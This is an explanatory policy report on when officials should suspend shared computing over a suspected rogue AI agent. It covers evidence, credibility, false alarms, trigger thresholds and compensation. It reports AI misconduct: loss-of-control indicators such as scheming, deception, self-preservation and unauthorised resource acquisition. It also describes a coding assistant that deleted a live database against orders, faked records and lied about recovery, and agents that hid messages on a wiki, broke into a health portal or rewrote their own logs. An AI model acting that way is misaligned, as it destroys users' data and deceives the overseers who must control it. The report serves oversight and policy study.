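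None of the three is close to becoming law. H.R. 9917 was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to U.S. Congress records, and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January. The cyber security bill has moved to the House of Lords, but the government said in September that it would not create a switch for AI. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described its draft as a translation of the company's policy ideas, which it had shared with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the statement and calls the situation "quite bad". Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

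### What the official would have to go on

Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the Cold War, when they tried to predict attacks from missile preparations and troop movements. They listed in advance the signs that an attack might be coming, then looked for evidence of them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has applied this method to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators:

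- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings.
- **Deception:** giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining computing, access or human help without permission.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that training taught it by mistake.
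- **Drift:** gradually becoming less safe in use.

Most of these are hard to detect without access to the model's reasoning or its behaviour in tests, which the official in Dublin doesn't have. Unauthorised resource acquisition, however, leaves traces on other people's machines, such as unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission and attempts to copy data out. The cloud company can look for these traces without the developer's help.

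| Evidence | What it could show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **The licensed firm's logs** | What the agent did, and under which accounts | The agent may have written them |
| **The developer's monitoring alerts** | Hidden actions, or reasoning that doesn't match them | They cover only the copies the developer can see |
| **The developer's own account** | What the model can do, and how it behaved in tests | The developer may want to protect itself |
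| **The cloud company's network records** | New accounts, strange connections, large transfers | Human criminals leave similar traces |
| **Reports from victims** | Break-ins and stolen passwords | They arrive after the harm has started |

Current monitors miss some cases, so the absence of an alert doesn't prove that a system is safe.

The network records are probably the most useful to the official, because an agent confined to a customer's account should not be able to change them. They are better evidence of a break-in than of an intruder nobody controls, because a thief with stolen credentials would also open accounts and move data. A transfer of about a terabyte to newly rented machines with specialised chips would be stronger evidence of an uncontrolled intruder, since it could be a large model copying itself, though it could also be an engineer's unannounced backup.

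Counting indicators would be a poor way to decide whether to shut down shared computing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5. The signs of level 4, "severe", include three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The researchers also describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite orders to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They classify this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, so a contained accident at one company showed all three of the level 4 signs above. The levels are meant to describe the general state of AI risk. If an official used them as a trigger for closing data centres, an incident like this one could be enough.

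Better records of near misses would also help the official estimate the base rate. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), members of the House of Lords disagree about how much to collect. Baroness Harding would require a final report on each data centre incident within about a month, including its likely cause and any effects abroad. Baroness Neville-Jones would exclude incidents that only "could have had" a significant impact. That would spare operators some paperwork but leave many near misses unrecorded.

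### Knowing that an attack is real may not be enough

RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, "Robot Insurgency", shows how much can depend on who is responsible. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. They list 50 players: 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group included only one official, while the fourth had only officials.

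Each two-hour session had two turns. In the first, an unknown attacker hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and similar reports came in from around the world. By the second, the AI agents responsible had started taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

The players couldn't choose a response in the first turn without guessing who the attacker was, because they wanted to confront China if it was responsible and work with it if a rogue agent was. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if the attackers were terrorists. The players therefore wanted a faster way to identify an AI agent's origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

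An official can take some measures without knowing the culprit. To justify a "no-regret" step such as isolating a data centre, the official only has to show that it is compromised. Asking China to close its own data centres would require evidence that a rogue agent was responsible, and that evidence would have to convince the Chinese government too.

When the players didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. A court would normally treat missing evidence as a reason to hold back, so a government and its judges could draw opposite conclusions from the same lack of evidence.

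The exercise was unrealistically easy in one respect, because the organisers supplied the answer after a week. Hugging Face and OpenAI also took about a week in July to establish whose agents had broken in, but the company running the agents cooperated with them. The official in Dublin may not get that cooperation.

### When a warning deserves to be believed

The official will often have to rely on someone who knows more and may have their own motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), by the economist Joel Sobel, models this situation. A sender who knows the truth advises a receiver, who has to act. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver can't tell which, but finds out after each decision whether the advice was true.

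An enemy who always lied would soon have no influence, so the enemy tells the truth for a while, especially when little is at stake, and saves the lie for a decision that matters. A record of accurate warnings makes the sender more believable, but it is weaker evidence when the stakes suddenly rise. A company might report small incidents accurately for years and still exaggerate the one that would shut down its largest competitor.

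Even slight suspicion of bias can make a warning much less useful. In the earlier example, a warning from a trusted source raised the chance of a real threat to 0.9%. If the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the sender would have given the warning regardless of the evidence, the warning raises the chance of a real threat to only 0.08%, which is below the 0.2% threshold for a $10 trillion loss. If the official puts the chance of bias at 1%, the warning raises the chance of a real threat to about 0.45%, and the official should still suspend.

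Warnings count for more when they come from independent sources. If two senders each have an independent 10% chance of bias, their two warnings together raise the chance of a real threat to about 0.7%. If they share the same motive, so that either both are biased or neither is, the second warning adds almost nothing and the chance stays at about 0.08%.

Agreement among several AI companies is weaker evidence than it looks. LawAI, a think tank, notes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower AI development within a few days of each other. They are rivals, and each would lose something in a slowdown. But they had all heard about the same incidents, and they could all benefit from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Outside evaluators may not be fully independent either. Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies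 could pay the evaluators who check them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, according to Hashim.

Critics have long accused AI companies of using fear as marketing, since a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court when it proposed giving governments that power. These interests are a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

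The accusation is also stronger against some warnings than others. A company that says its next model may be dangerous could attract investors, but one that says it has lost control of an agent and needs help is likely to lose customers and invite lawsuits. Courts similarly give extra weight to statements that damage the person who made them. A company would be more believable still if it stopped its own profitable services while it investigated, because few would give up that revenue for publicity.

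The same incentives make reassurance less believable. According to LawAI, OpenAI admitted only after the Hugging Face breach became public that its agents had also used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broken into a non-public Australian government health portal. OpenAI may have needed time to discover these incidents. Either way, the official should take a developer's first admission seriously and give much less weight to its first claim that everything is under control.

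In the Dublin case, the Californian developer is somewhere in between. Its warning is embarrassing, but it can blame the firm that licensed the model, and it loses little if the Irish buildings close. The licensed firm has reasons to insist that its logs are clean, and the cloud company that closing eleven accounts will be enough. The official would have more reason to doubt a warning from a competitor of the developer, unless the competitor ran its own services in the same buildings and would lose them too.

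The official can avoid much of this problem by asking for evidence they can check. A sender who has really seen a rogue agent should be able to name accounts, network addresses or the times of particular connections, and the cloud company can compare these with its own records within minutes. The sender's motives then matter much less. If a rival demands a shutdown but won't share details it could reveal without harming itself, the official should investigate but not suspend. They should also call back on a number they already had, in case a criminal or the agent itself is impersonating the developer.

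Governments may have better reasons for secrecy. An intelligence agency that explains how it found an AI agent could expose an intercepted channel or an informant, and may then be unable to find the next one. But a government that gives no evidence may not persuade anyone. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain took the unusual step of publishing intelligence about Russian plans. Some European governments still doubted that Russia would invade, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons.

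Intelligence about a rogue agent may be easier to verify than intelligence about an invasion. American officials could tell Irish officials which machines to examine and what to look for, without explaining how they knew. If Irish investigators found the agent there, they would have their own evidence to show a minister, a judge or the Portuguese government. If they found nothing, Irish officials would have to decide whether the Americans were wrong or the agent had already moved.

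## Whether false alarms weaken the response to later ones

If the official suspends the Irish buildings and investigators later establish that no rogue agent existed, the cloud company may argue before it obeys at the next warning, and Portugal may refuse to cooperate. This would be the cry-wolf effect, in which people become less willing to respond to warnings after earlier ones prove false. If the effect is strong, the thresholds calculated so far are too low, because the calculations include the services lost in a false alarm but not the weaker response to the next suspension.

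### Evidence from shocks and storms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested whether false alarms weaken later responses in laboratory experiments for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Their heart rates and other physical signs of fear generally rose less the second time. Because Breznitz controlled the threats, this is good evidence that a cancelled threat reduces fear of the next one. It is weaker evidence that people take fewer precautions after a false alarm, since the volunteers could do nothing to avoid the shock.

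Outside the laboratory, the effect is harder to find. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes a study of hurricane evacuations by Dow and Susan Cutter. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, the researchers interviewed 271 people outside shops in two South Carolina resorts. They found that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that about three-quarters had made the same choice both times.

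The rise in evacuations doesn't prove that the first false alarm did no harm. Fran was the stronger storm, and more people might have left if Bertha had never happened. But when the researchers asked about the next hurricane, most of those who planned to stay thought their homes were safe, and only a few blamed earlier false alarms. Residents relied on the Weather Channel and seldom trusted advice from the officials who gave the evacuation orders. People in Portugal would have no similar source to tell them whether an AI agent was heading toward them.

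Tornadoes provide more data, since about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. This is the most worrying result in the field because it measures deaths rather than opinions. However, the study did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the model left out.

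For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone, within a month of one of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had done. If a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter were about 39% lower. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach completed the survey, and the researchers urge considerable caution about the result.

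*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents had acted on a warning. It used four online surveys, conducted in the summer of 2016, with 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Chance alone probably doesn't explain why this result differs from that of Trainor's team. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the surveys are hard to reconcile with the odds of acting falling by more than about 6% for each ten-point rise in the ratio, which is a third of the fall Trainor's team found.

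The two groups may have had different past experience of false alarms. False-alarm ratios in the later study averaged about 88%, and almost a third of its participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. Perhaps people there had already adjusted to false alarms, so a few more made no difference. If so, the first few false alarms over AI could cause most of the decline in how people respond to later ones.

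### Why the studies disagree

Most people don't know how often their warnings are false. Trainor and colleagues point out that the US weather service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false, or why. Almost two-thirds of their respondents rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the real ratio in most areas was above 50%. Lim and colleagues found that people guessed 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and that people in counties with more false alarms did not guess higher. A study that uses the actual ratio therefore measures something different from one that uses people's impressions of it.

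Even the studies of people's impressions of false alarms conflict. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey and found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. For real warnings, however, Lim and colleagues found that people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. People who take shelter at every siren may have more reason to remember the false alarms. A survey that questions people only once can't show which came first, the belief or the behavior.

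People also distinguish a near miss from a baseless alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened or changed course, while 35% described a warning without good cause, including some who thought the forecasters had lied. Hurricane Bertha was a near miss, and residents of Myrtle Beach could see from the wind damage that the governor had reason to worry. The public may forgive the shutdown if the Irish investigators find a real agent that turns out to be harmless, but probably not if the eleven suspicious accounts belong to an engineer who forgot to register them.

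How disruptive the response is also matters. Sheltering from a tornado may mean half an hour in a basement, and Lim's participants said that false alarms mostly left them relieved and grateful, and no angrier than the warning itself had. Hospital staff who cancelled a day of operations because of a false alarm would be less grateful. The tornado studies could therefore underestimate how much a mistaken suspension would weaken later responses, even if the most reassuring of them are right.

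In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), 354 psychology students played managers of a road company, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was cheaper on average when the chance of frost was above 20%. One group received 45 computer-generated recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms. Another received 56, of which 38 (68%) were false alarms. The second group followed the advice less often, trusted it less and made worse decisions, although the researchers considered the effect only moderate.

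The second group also received slightly worse advice. Only two of its eleven extra recommendations (18%) were correct, just below the level at which salting saves money, so a student who ignored all eleven would have saved a little. Some of the apparent cry-wolf effect may therefore be a sensible reaction to a trigger that is too sensitive. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not make students significantly more compliant, and reducing it a lot led to worse decisions.

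False alarms may also make people less willing to pay for warnings. *Weathering Climate Change* describes an experiment in which farmers who had experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds of a forecasting game and offered less money for a real forecast service. After a mistaken suspension, a parliament might likewise cut the budget of the team that recommended it.

### Operators who answer only some alarms

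A suspension order would reach the staff of cloud companies first. Research on people who monitor machinery is less reassuring than the research on storms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

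This habit is called probability matching, and it works badly. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and responds to a quarter of them will catch only a quarter of the real emergencies. If a missed emergency is much worse than an interruption, responding to every alarm is better. In the earlier example, a first warning was correct 0.9% of the time. Staff who matched their response rate to that figure would obey about one suspension order in 110.

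Real operators would probably do better than the students, who had little to lose, because a cloud company could face heavy fines. But even a company that didn't dare refuse might delay. Wiczorek and Meyer found that when people thought a situation was risky, alarm systems prone to false alarms made them look for more information before deciding. Residents of Carnation, Washington, have heard repeated false sirens warning that a dam upstream had failed. One told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore," and said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought that was probably wrong.

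Checking is often wise, and the official in Dublin should do it too. But if every operator then checks separately, each check delays compliance with the order, even if everyone eventually obeys.

### Two vaccine pauses

The closest recent parallel to a precautionary suspension may be the pause in AstraZeneca vaccinations in March 2021, when more than a dozen European countries stopped using the company's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare but dangerous blood clots. Within days, the European medicines regulator concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it. YouGov polls found that the share of people who considered the vaccine safe had fallen from 59% to 38% in Spain and from 54% to 36% in Italy.

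The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine the following month, after six cases of clotting among nearly seven million doses, and lifted the pause ten days later. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who thought that vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%. Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held up much better in Europe and America.

These polls are good evidence that confidence fell at about the time of the pauses, but not that the pauses caused the whole fall. News of the clots came out at almost the same time and would have frightened some people even without the pauses. Britain kept using AstraZeneca's vaccine that March, and about three-quarters of Britons still considered it safe. The vaccine was developed at Oxford, though, so Britons may have been more willing to defend it. Regulators later accepted that both vaccines could cause the clots in very rare cases,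 so the pauses were not simply false alarms, and some of the lost confidence was a reasonable response to new information.

After the pauses, people lost much more confidence in the product the authorities had stopped than in its competitors. A mistaken suspension in Dublin might similarly hurt Irish data centres much more than cloud computing in general.

### Israel in 1973 and Europe in 2022

Suspending shared computing across borders would depend on the cooperation of governments, which may remember false alarms longer than homeowners do. Two famous warnings of war seem to support this, but neither is conclusive.

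In the spring of 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing to attack Israel. Israel's head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, but the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered an expensive partial mobilisation in May. No attack came. In early October, Egypt and Syria massed their forces, and Zeira again advised that war was unlikely. Israel did not order a large mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before both countries attacked.

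The false alarm in May had made Zeira look right and Elazar look wasteful, so Israel's leaders had some reason to trust Zeira in October. But the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, gave more weight to a fixed belief among intelligence officers that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel. That belief predated the May alarm and could have caused the same hesitation without it. Egypt had also disguised its preparations as an exercise. The cry-wolf effect is a plausible contributor, but there is no way to know whether Israel would have responded differently in October without the mobilisation in May.

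An adversary can also produce false alarms deliberately. In 1973, Egypt called up reservists and sent them home many times, which made the final call-up before its attack on Israel look routine. A hostile government could fake several AI emergencies before a real attack, with little risk or effort, so that the public in the target country loses patience with repeated suspensions of computing.

The second case is weaker. Some European governments doubted the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, partly because of the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Yet Britain had made those claims too, and its officials believed the warnings in 2022. France had opposed the Iraq war and might have been sceptical of American intelligence anyway. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that the French had expected the losses from conquering Ukraine to deter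 Russia. They could have disagreed about Moscow's intentions even without the false claims about Iraq.

Russia had also raised a more recent false alarm by massing troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawing some of them. Analysts who expected a repeat may have been thinking of that April rather than of 2003. If the Iraq false alarm did weaken the response, it did so 19 years later, a far longer gap than any of the storm studies could have detected.

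### When a stricter trigger is better

If false alarms do weaken later responses, an authority has to decide how many it can afford. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, built a model for this problem. It has three parts: how well the signal detects the danger, how people respond given what they remember of earlier alerts, and how much harm they can still prevent in the time left. In simplified form, the average benefit of a warning system during a real emergency is:

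(chance of catching the threat) × (chance that people comply, given past alarms) × (loss they can still prevent)

A more sensitive trigger increases the first and third factors, because it misses fewer emergencies and gives earlier warning, but its false alarms reduce the second. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* gives the example of a smoke alarm. If it is too sensitive, people switch it off, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the fire is out of control before the alarm sounds.

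In a hypothetical example, an authority expects one real AI threat and can choose between two triggers. The lenient trigger is certain to catch the threat, after nine false alarms. The strict trigger has an 80% chance of catching it, after four false alarms. Operators have a 90% chance of complying in time with the first shutdown order, and each false alarm cuts that chance by a fixed fraction, d, of its current value. The chance of stopping the threat is then 0.9 × (1 − d)⁹ with the lenient trigger and 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − d)⁴ with the strict one.

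| Compliance lost with each false alarm | Lenient trigger stops the threat | Strict trigger stops the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90% | 72% |
| **2%** | 75% | 66% |
| **4.4%** | 60% | 60% |
| **10%** | 35% | 47% |

The strict trigger is better when (1 − d)⁵ is less than 0.8, which happens when each false alarm removes more than about 4.4% of the remaining compliance. This comparison leaves out the direct cost of suspending computing for five more false alarms, which is $100 billion at $20 billion each. Including that cost lowers the break-even point only to about 4% if $10 trillion is at stake, but to a little under 2% if $1 trillion is at stake.

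Nobody has measured d for shutdown orders, and the evidence from other alarms is mixed. In the long run, 90% of the lenient trigger's alarms would be false, compared with 83% of the strict one's. By Trainor and colleagues' estimate, that seven-point difference would lower the odds of acting by about an eighth. The lenient trigger would still do better, since compliance with its orders can be up to a fifth lower than with the strict trigger's before it does worse. The strict trigger would do better if operators, like Bliss's students, obeyed alarms about as often as the alarms were true. They would then obey 10% of the lenient trigger's orders and 17% of the strict one's, so the lenient trigger would stop 10% of real threats and the strict one 13%.

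The example also assumes that trust never recovers. If the false alarms were years apart, operators would have time to forget them and new staff would never have experienced them, which favours the lenient trigger. Missed threats can also damage trust, as Paté-Cornell notes, and the strict trigger misses one in five.

A stricter trigger may also delay the shutdown. When the US weather service concentrated on reducing false tornado alarms, the average warning time fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and warning times affect casualties by about the same amount, so improving one by worsening the other would not save lives. Lost time could matter much more with an AI agent that is copying itself than with a tornado.

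### Keeping trust after a false alarm

An authority can also try to make each false alarm less damaging, for example by stating the probability. In the road-salting experiment, telling students the chance of frost improved their compliance and their decisions, and Insurance Journal reports that it helped more than reducing the number of false alarms. A likely reason, according to *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which describes a similar game, is that a recommendation without a probability sounds certain, so people lose faith in it when it proves wrong. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation worked well. Explaining how the forecaster had reached the recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

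A false alarm can do more damage to operators' trust if the government has overstated how reliable its warnings are. Suppose operators think a warning system is equally likely to be worthless or as good as the government says. If the government has implied that 90% of its warnings are real, one false alarm cuts the operators' belief that the system is good from 50% to 9%. If it has said that only 10% are real, one false alarm cuts their belief to 47%, and even nine in a row leave it at 28%. A government that expects most of its warnings to be false should therefore tell everyone so before the first suspension.

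An honest figure may sound too small to act on. A hospital manager who hears that there is a 0.9% chance of a rogue agent may conclude that the government is overreacting. The government could add to the order that the danger is about ninety times its usual level, that the possible loss is enormous, and that the hospital should switch to its paper records now. The experiments used chances of frost far higher than 1%, so this wording would need testing before an emergency.

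After a false alarm, the authority should quickly explain what happened. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile, and took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises authorities to explain why such errors occur and to tell the public both what they know about a threat and what they don't. It also says false alarms can even improve awareness if officials use them to educate people. That may be optimistic for a mass suspension, but a prompt account could at least help people recognise a near miss. If the Irish investigators found stolen passwords and a half-finished attempt to copy a model, the hospital should hear about it within days.

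The explanation will be more convincing if someone other than the official who gave the order checks it. An independent review could publish what the official knew at each hour, how likely the threat seemed and which tests were still running. Britain's Butler review of the Iraq intelligence found in 2004 that the government's public dossier had left out important warnings about how weak the evidence was, and a review of a suspension could look for the same fault. It could also record the system's false-alarm ratio over time, which PrepareCenter recommends treating as a measure of performance. That record would help the next official estimate the base rate.

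Reviewers would have to judge the decision by the evidence available at the time. If a review meant to preserve trust treated every false alarm as a failure, officials would learn to wait for proof and would miss real emergencies. Compensating the people who lost service could also help keep them willing to comply. Portugal and Denmark should receive the full findings, including the secret parts if possible, because nobody in Dublin can order them to cooperate next time.

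## Who pays, and how that changes the decision

Compensation affects who wants a suspension, as well as how people respond to the next warning, because someone who pays for only one kind of mistake, either suspending needlessly or failing to suspend in a real emergency, will set the threshold for suspending in the wrong place.

Suppose the decision-maker bears a share a of the suspension's cost, C, and a share b of the loss it would prevent, L. If they consider only their own losses and the suspension would work completely, they will suspend when:

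p > aC/(bL)

A decision maker that considers just its own losses will use the correct threshold, C/L, only if it bears equal shares of the cost of a suspension (C) and the loss from a catastrophe (L). If C is $20 billion and L is $10 trillion, the correct threshold is 0.2%. A cloud company might bear $2 billion of the cost of a suspension, but in a catastrophe it can't lose more than it is worth, say $200 billion. Its own threshold would therefore be 1%, five times too high. After a first warning, when the chance of a real threat is 0.9%, the company would want to keep the machines on, although the risk is already above the correct threshold. An agency that expected blame only for a catastrophe would have the opposite bias and shut the machines down too readily.

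### California's power cuts

Electricity companies in California face a similar imbalance. In dry, windy weather a live power line can start a wildfire, so the companies sometimes cut the power first. If they leave it on and a line starts a fire, courts can make them pay for the property damage even if they were not negligent. According to *Wildfire-Related Contingencies*, from the annual accounts of PG&E, the state's largest utility, courts reason that the community that benefits from the power lines should share the losses, and they assume that the company can recover the money from its customers.

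PG&E had paid $3.3 billion by the end of 2025 over three fires that began between 2019 and 2022. Earlier fires had left it with $30 billion in liabilities and driven it into bankruptcy, according to *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025). The people suing over the three later fires argue, among other things, that PG&E should have cut the power.

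Customers who lose power have much weaker claims. The utilities are not liable for the full cost of a shutoff to society (Nong, 2020, *Addressing the Social Costs of De-Energizing Power Lines to Reduce Wildfire Risk*). In 2019, the year of its bankruptcy, PG&E cut off 2 million customers, counting a household or business again each time it lost power (Specht, 2022, *California Utilities Shut Off Power for Fewer People*). The outages lasted one to two days on average, and one circuit lost power six times that year.

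City Journal's *Fire on the Mountain* puts the cost of a single shutoff that October at $850 million to $1.7 billion for 750,000 customers, or about $1,100 to $2,300 each. After pressure from the governor, PG&E credited households $100 and businesses $250. The article also criticizes PG&E for leaving customers' costs out of its estimate of what future shutoffs would cost. The Manhattan Institute (2020), the think tank that publishes City Journal, called the shutoffs "low-cost insurance for utility executives and shareholders" and concluded that they cost far more than they were worth.

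That conclusion is less certain than the critics suggest. Nong valued the same lost electricity both at its retail price and by the economic output it supports, and the second figure was about 75 times the first. The benefit is just as hard to estimate, because it comes from preventing rare fires such as the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in 2018. The state regulator provides better evidence of skewed incentives. It required PG&E to weigh the dangers of cutting the power against the danger of fire, and found that the company had failed to do so in 2019.

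Anthony Gantner, a PG&E customer, sued the company for $2.5 billion on behalf of everyone affected by its power shutoffs. He argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its grid for decades. He did not claim that they were needless or broke the regulator's rules. In *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (Liu, 2023), the California Supreme Court unanimously barred the claim, because state law forbids lawsuits that would interfere with the regulator's work. The regulator wanted utilities to consider only public safety when deciding on a shutoff, and the judges feared that the prospect of paying damages would influence that decision. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then applied the ruling and rejected the claim in *Anthony Gantner v. PG&E Corporation*.

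The judges had good reason to worry, but liability for fires already pushes the same decision toward a shutoff. Barring claims over shutoffs doesn't remove that distortion, only the opposite one. Liu acknowledged that some customers might never be compensated, since the regulator can't award damages, and referred them to the legislature. The ruling leaves open whether customers can sue over a shutoff that broke the rules.

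The regulator can still fine a utility. It fined PG&E $106 million over the 2019 shutoffs, mostly because the company gave no advance notice to some 50,000 customers, including about 1,100 with medical needs. The money did not go to customers as damages, but the fine gave PG&E a reason to handle later shutoffs better.

Since then PG&E has learned to cut off fewer people by installing switches that isolate smaller parts of the grid. The number of customers affected fell sharply in 2020 and 2021, although the outages were no shorter. PG&E also made its safety equipment more sensitive on dangerous days, so that a line switches off when a branch touches it. Warner and colleagues estimate that this reduces a circuit's chance of starting a fire on such a day by 82%. PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report* gives an average outage of 137 minutes under these settings, and counts only four precautionary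 shutoffs that year. The weather varies from year to year, so PG&E's changes don't account for all of the improvement, but it suggests that fines, public anger and better equipment can partly substitute for lawsuits.

Narrower cuts can also miss the danger. On 23 October 2019, PG&E began a power shutoff that affected about 177,000 customers. The Kincade fire started that evening, and state investigators blamed PG&E's equipment. The company had switched off local lines but left a high-voltage line running. An official who shuts down the computers in one building but leaves those next door running takes the same kind of risk.

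### When the law makes a government pay

The owners of suspended data centres, and their customers, would probably ask the government for compensation. American law has long allowed officials to destroy property in an emergency without paying for it. In December 1849, as fire spread through San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had Pascal Surocco's house blown up to make a firebreak. Surocco said he could have saved more of his goods if Geary had left the house alone. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court ruled that Geary owed him nothing. Under that ruling, anyone may destroy property to stop a fire if doing so is necessary or appears to be, and is liable otherwise.

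The US Supreme Court took a similar view of wartime demolition in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). As Japanese forces approached Manila in December 1941, the American army blew up several companies' oil terminals. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles but refused to pay for the terminals, and the court upheld that refusal by seven votes to two. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought the public should bear the loss when the government sacrifices one person's property for everyone's benefit.

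A company could also rely on the US Constitution, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. But courts distinguish between taking property and stopping a danger. Palmyra, New Jersey, closed a flea market for about five months because the ground contained unexploded shells from an old army testing site. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the town owed the market's owner nothing. A cloud company whose building held a rogue agent would be in much the same position as that owner.

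The hospital has a stronger case than Surocco. His house would probably have burned anyway, so he lost little by Geary's decision. If the alarm in Dublin is false, the hospital lost its appointment system only because the official acted. That makes it harder to justify leaving the hospital with the loss, even though the official acted reasonably. American courts might still reject its claim, because apparent necessity is enough to defeat it.

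In 1942, British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese. The House of Lords ruled in 1964, by three votes to two, that the government had to compensate the company. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation for such damage and applied to past cases, so the company lost its right to be paid. The Act covers only war, but it shows that a legislature may take away a legal right to compensation when the amount owed is large enough.

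In Ireland and Britain, owners could also invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. Judges would ask whether the government had struck a fair balance between the public interest and the burden on the owner. They are much less likely to require payment for a short restriction on using a building than for its permanent loss.

Neither of the two shutdown proposals with a published text settles who pays. NC12, the amendment in the UK Parliament, lets operators seek compensation through the High Court if they face enforcement measures, but not if they obey the first order without argument. A company that hesitates could therefore have a better chance of compensation than one that complies at once, even though officials need immediate compliance in an emergency.

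The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, has no clause compensating the company or its customers for a shutdown. It would also exempt from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies give the government, so customers would find it harder to learn whether a shutdown order had been justified.

### Aid that governments invent afterwards

Without a law in place, governments often decide after an emergency whom to help. On 11 September 2001, the American government grounded all civilian flights, which began to resume two days later. By 22 September, a law had granted airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The cash covered their losses through the end of the year from both the attacks and the grounding. Hotels and travel agents that had lost the same customers received nothing under the law.

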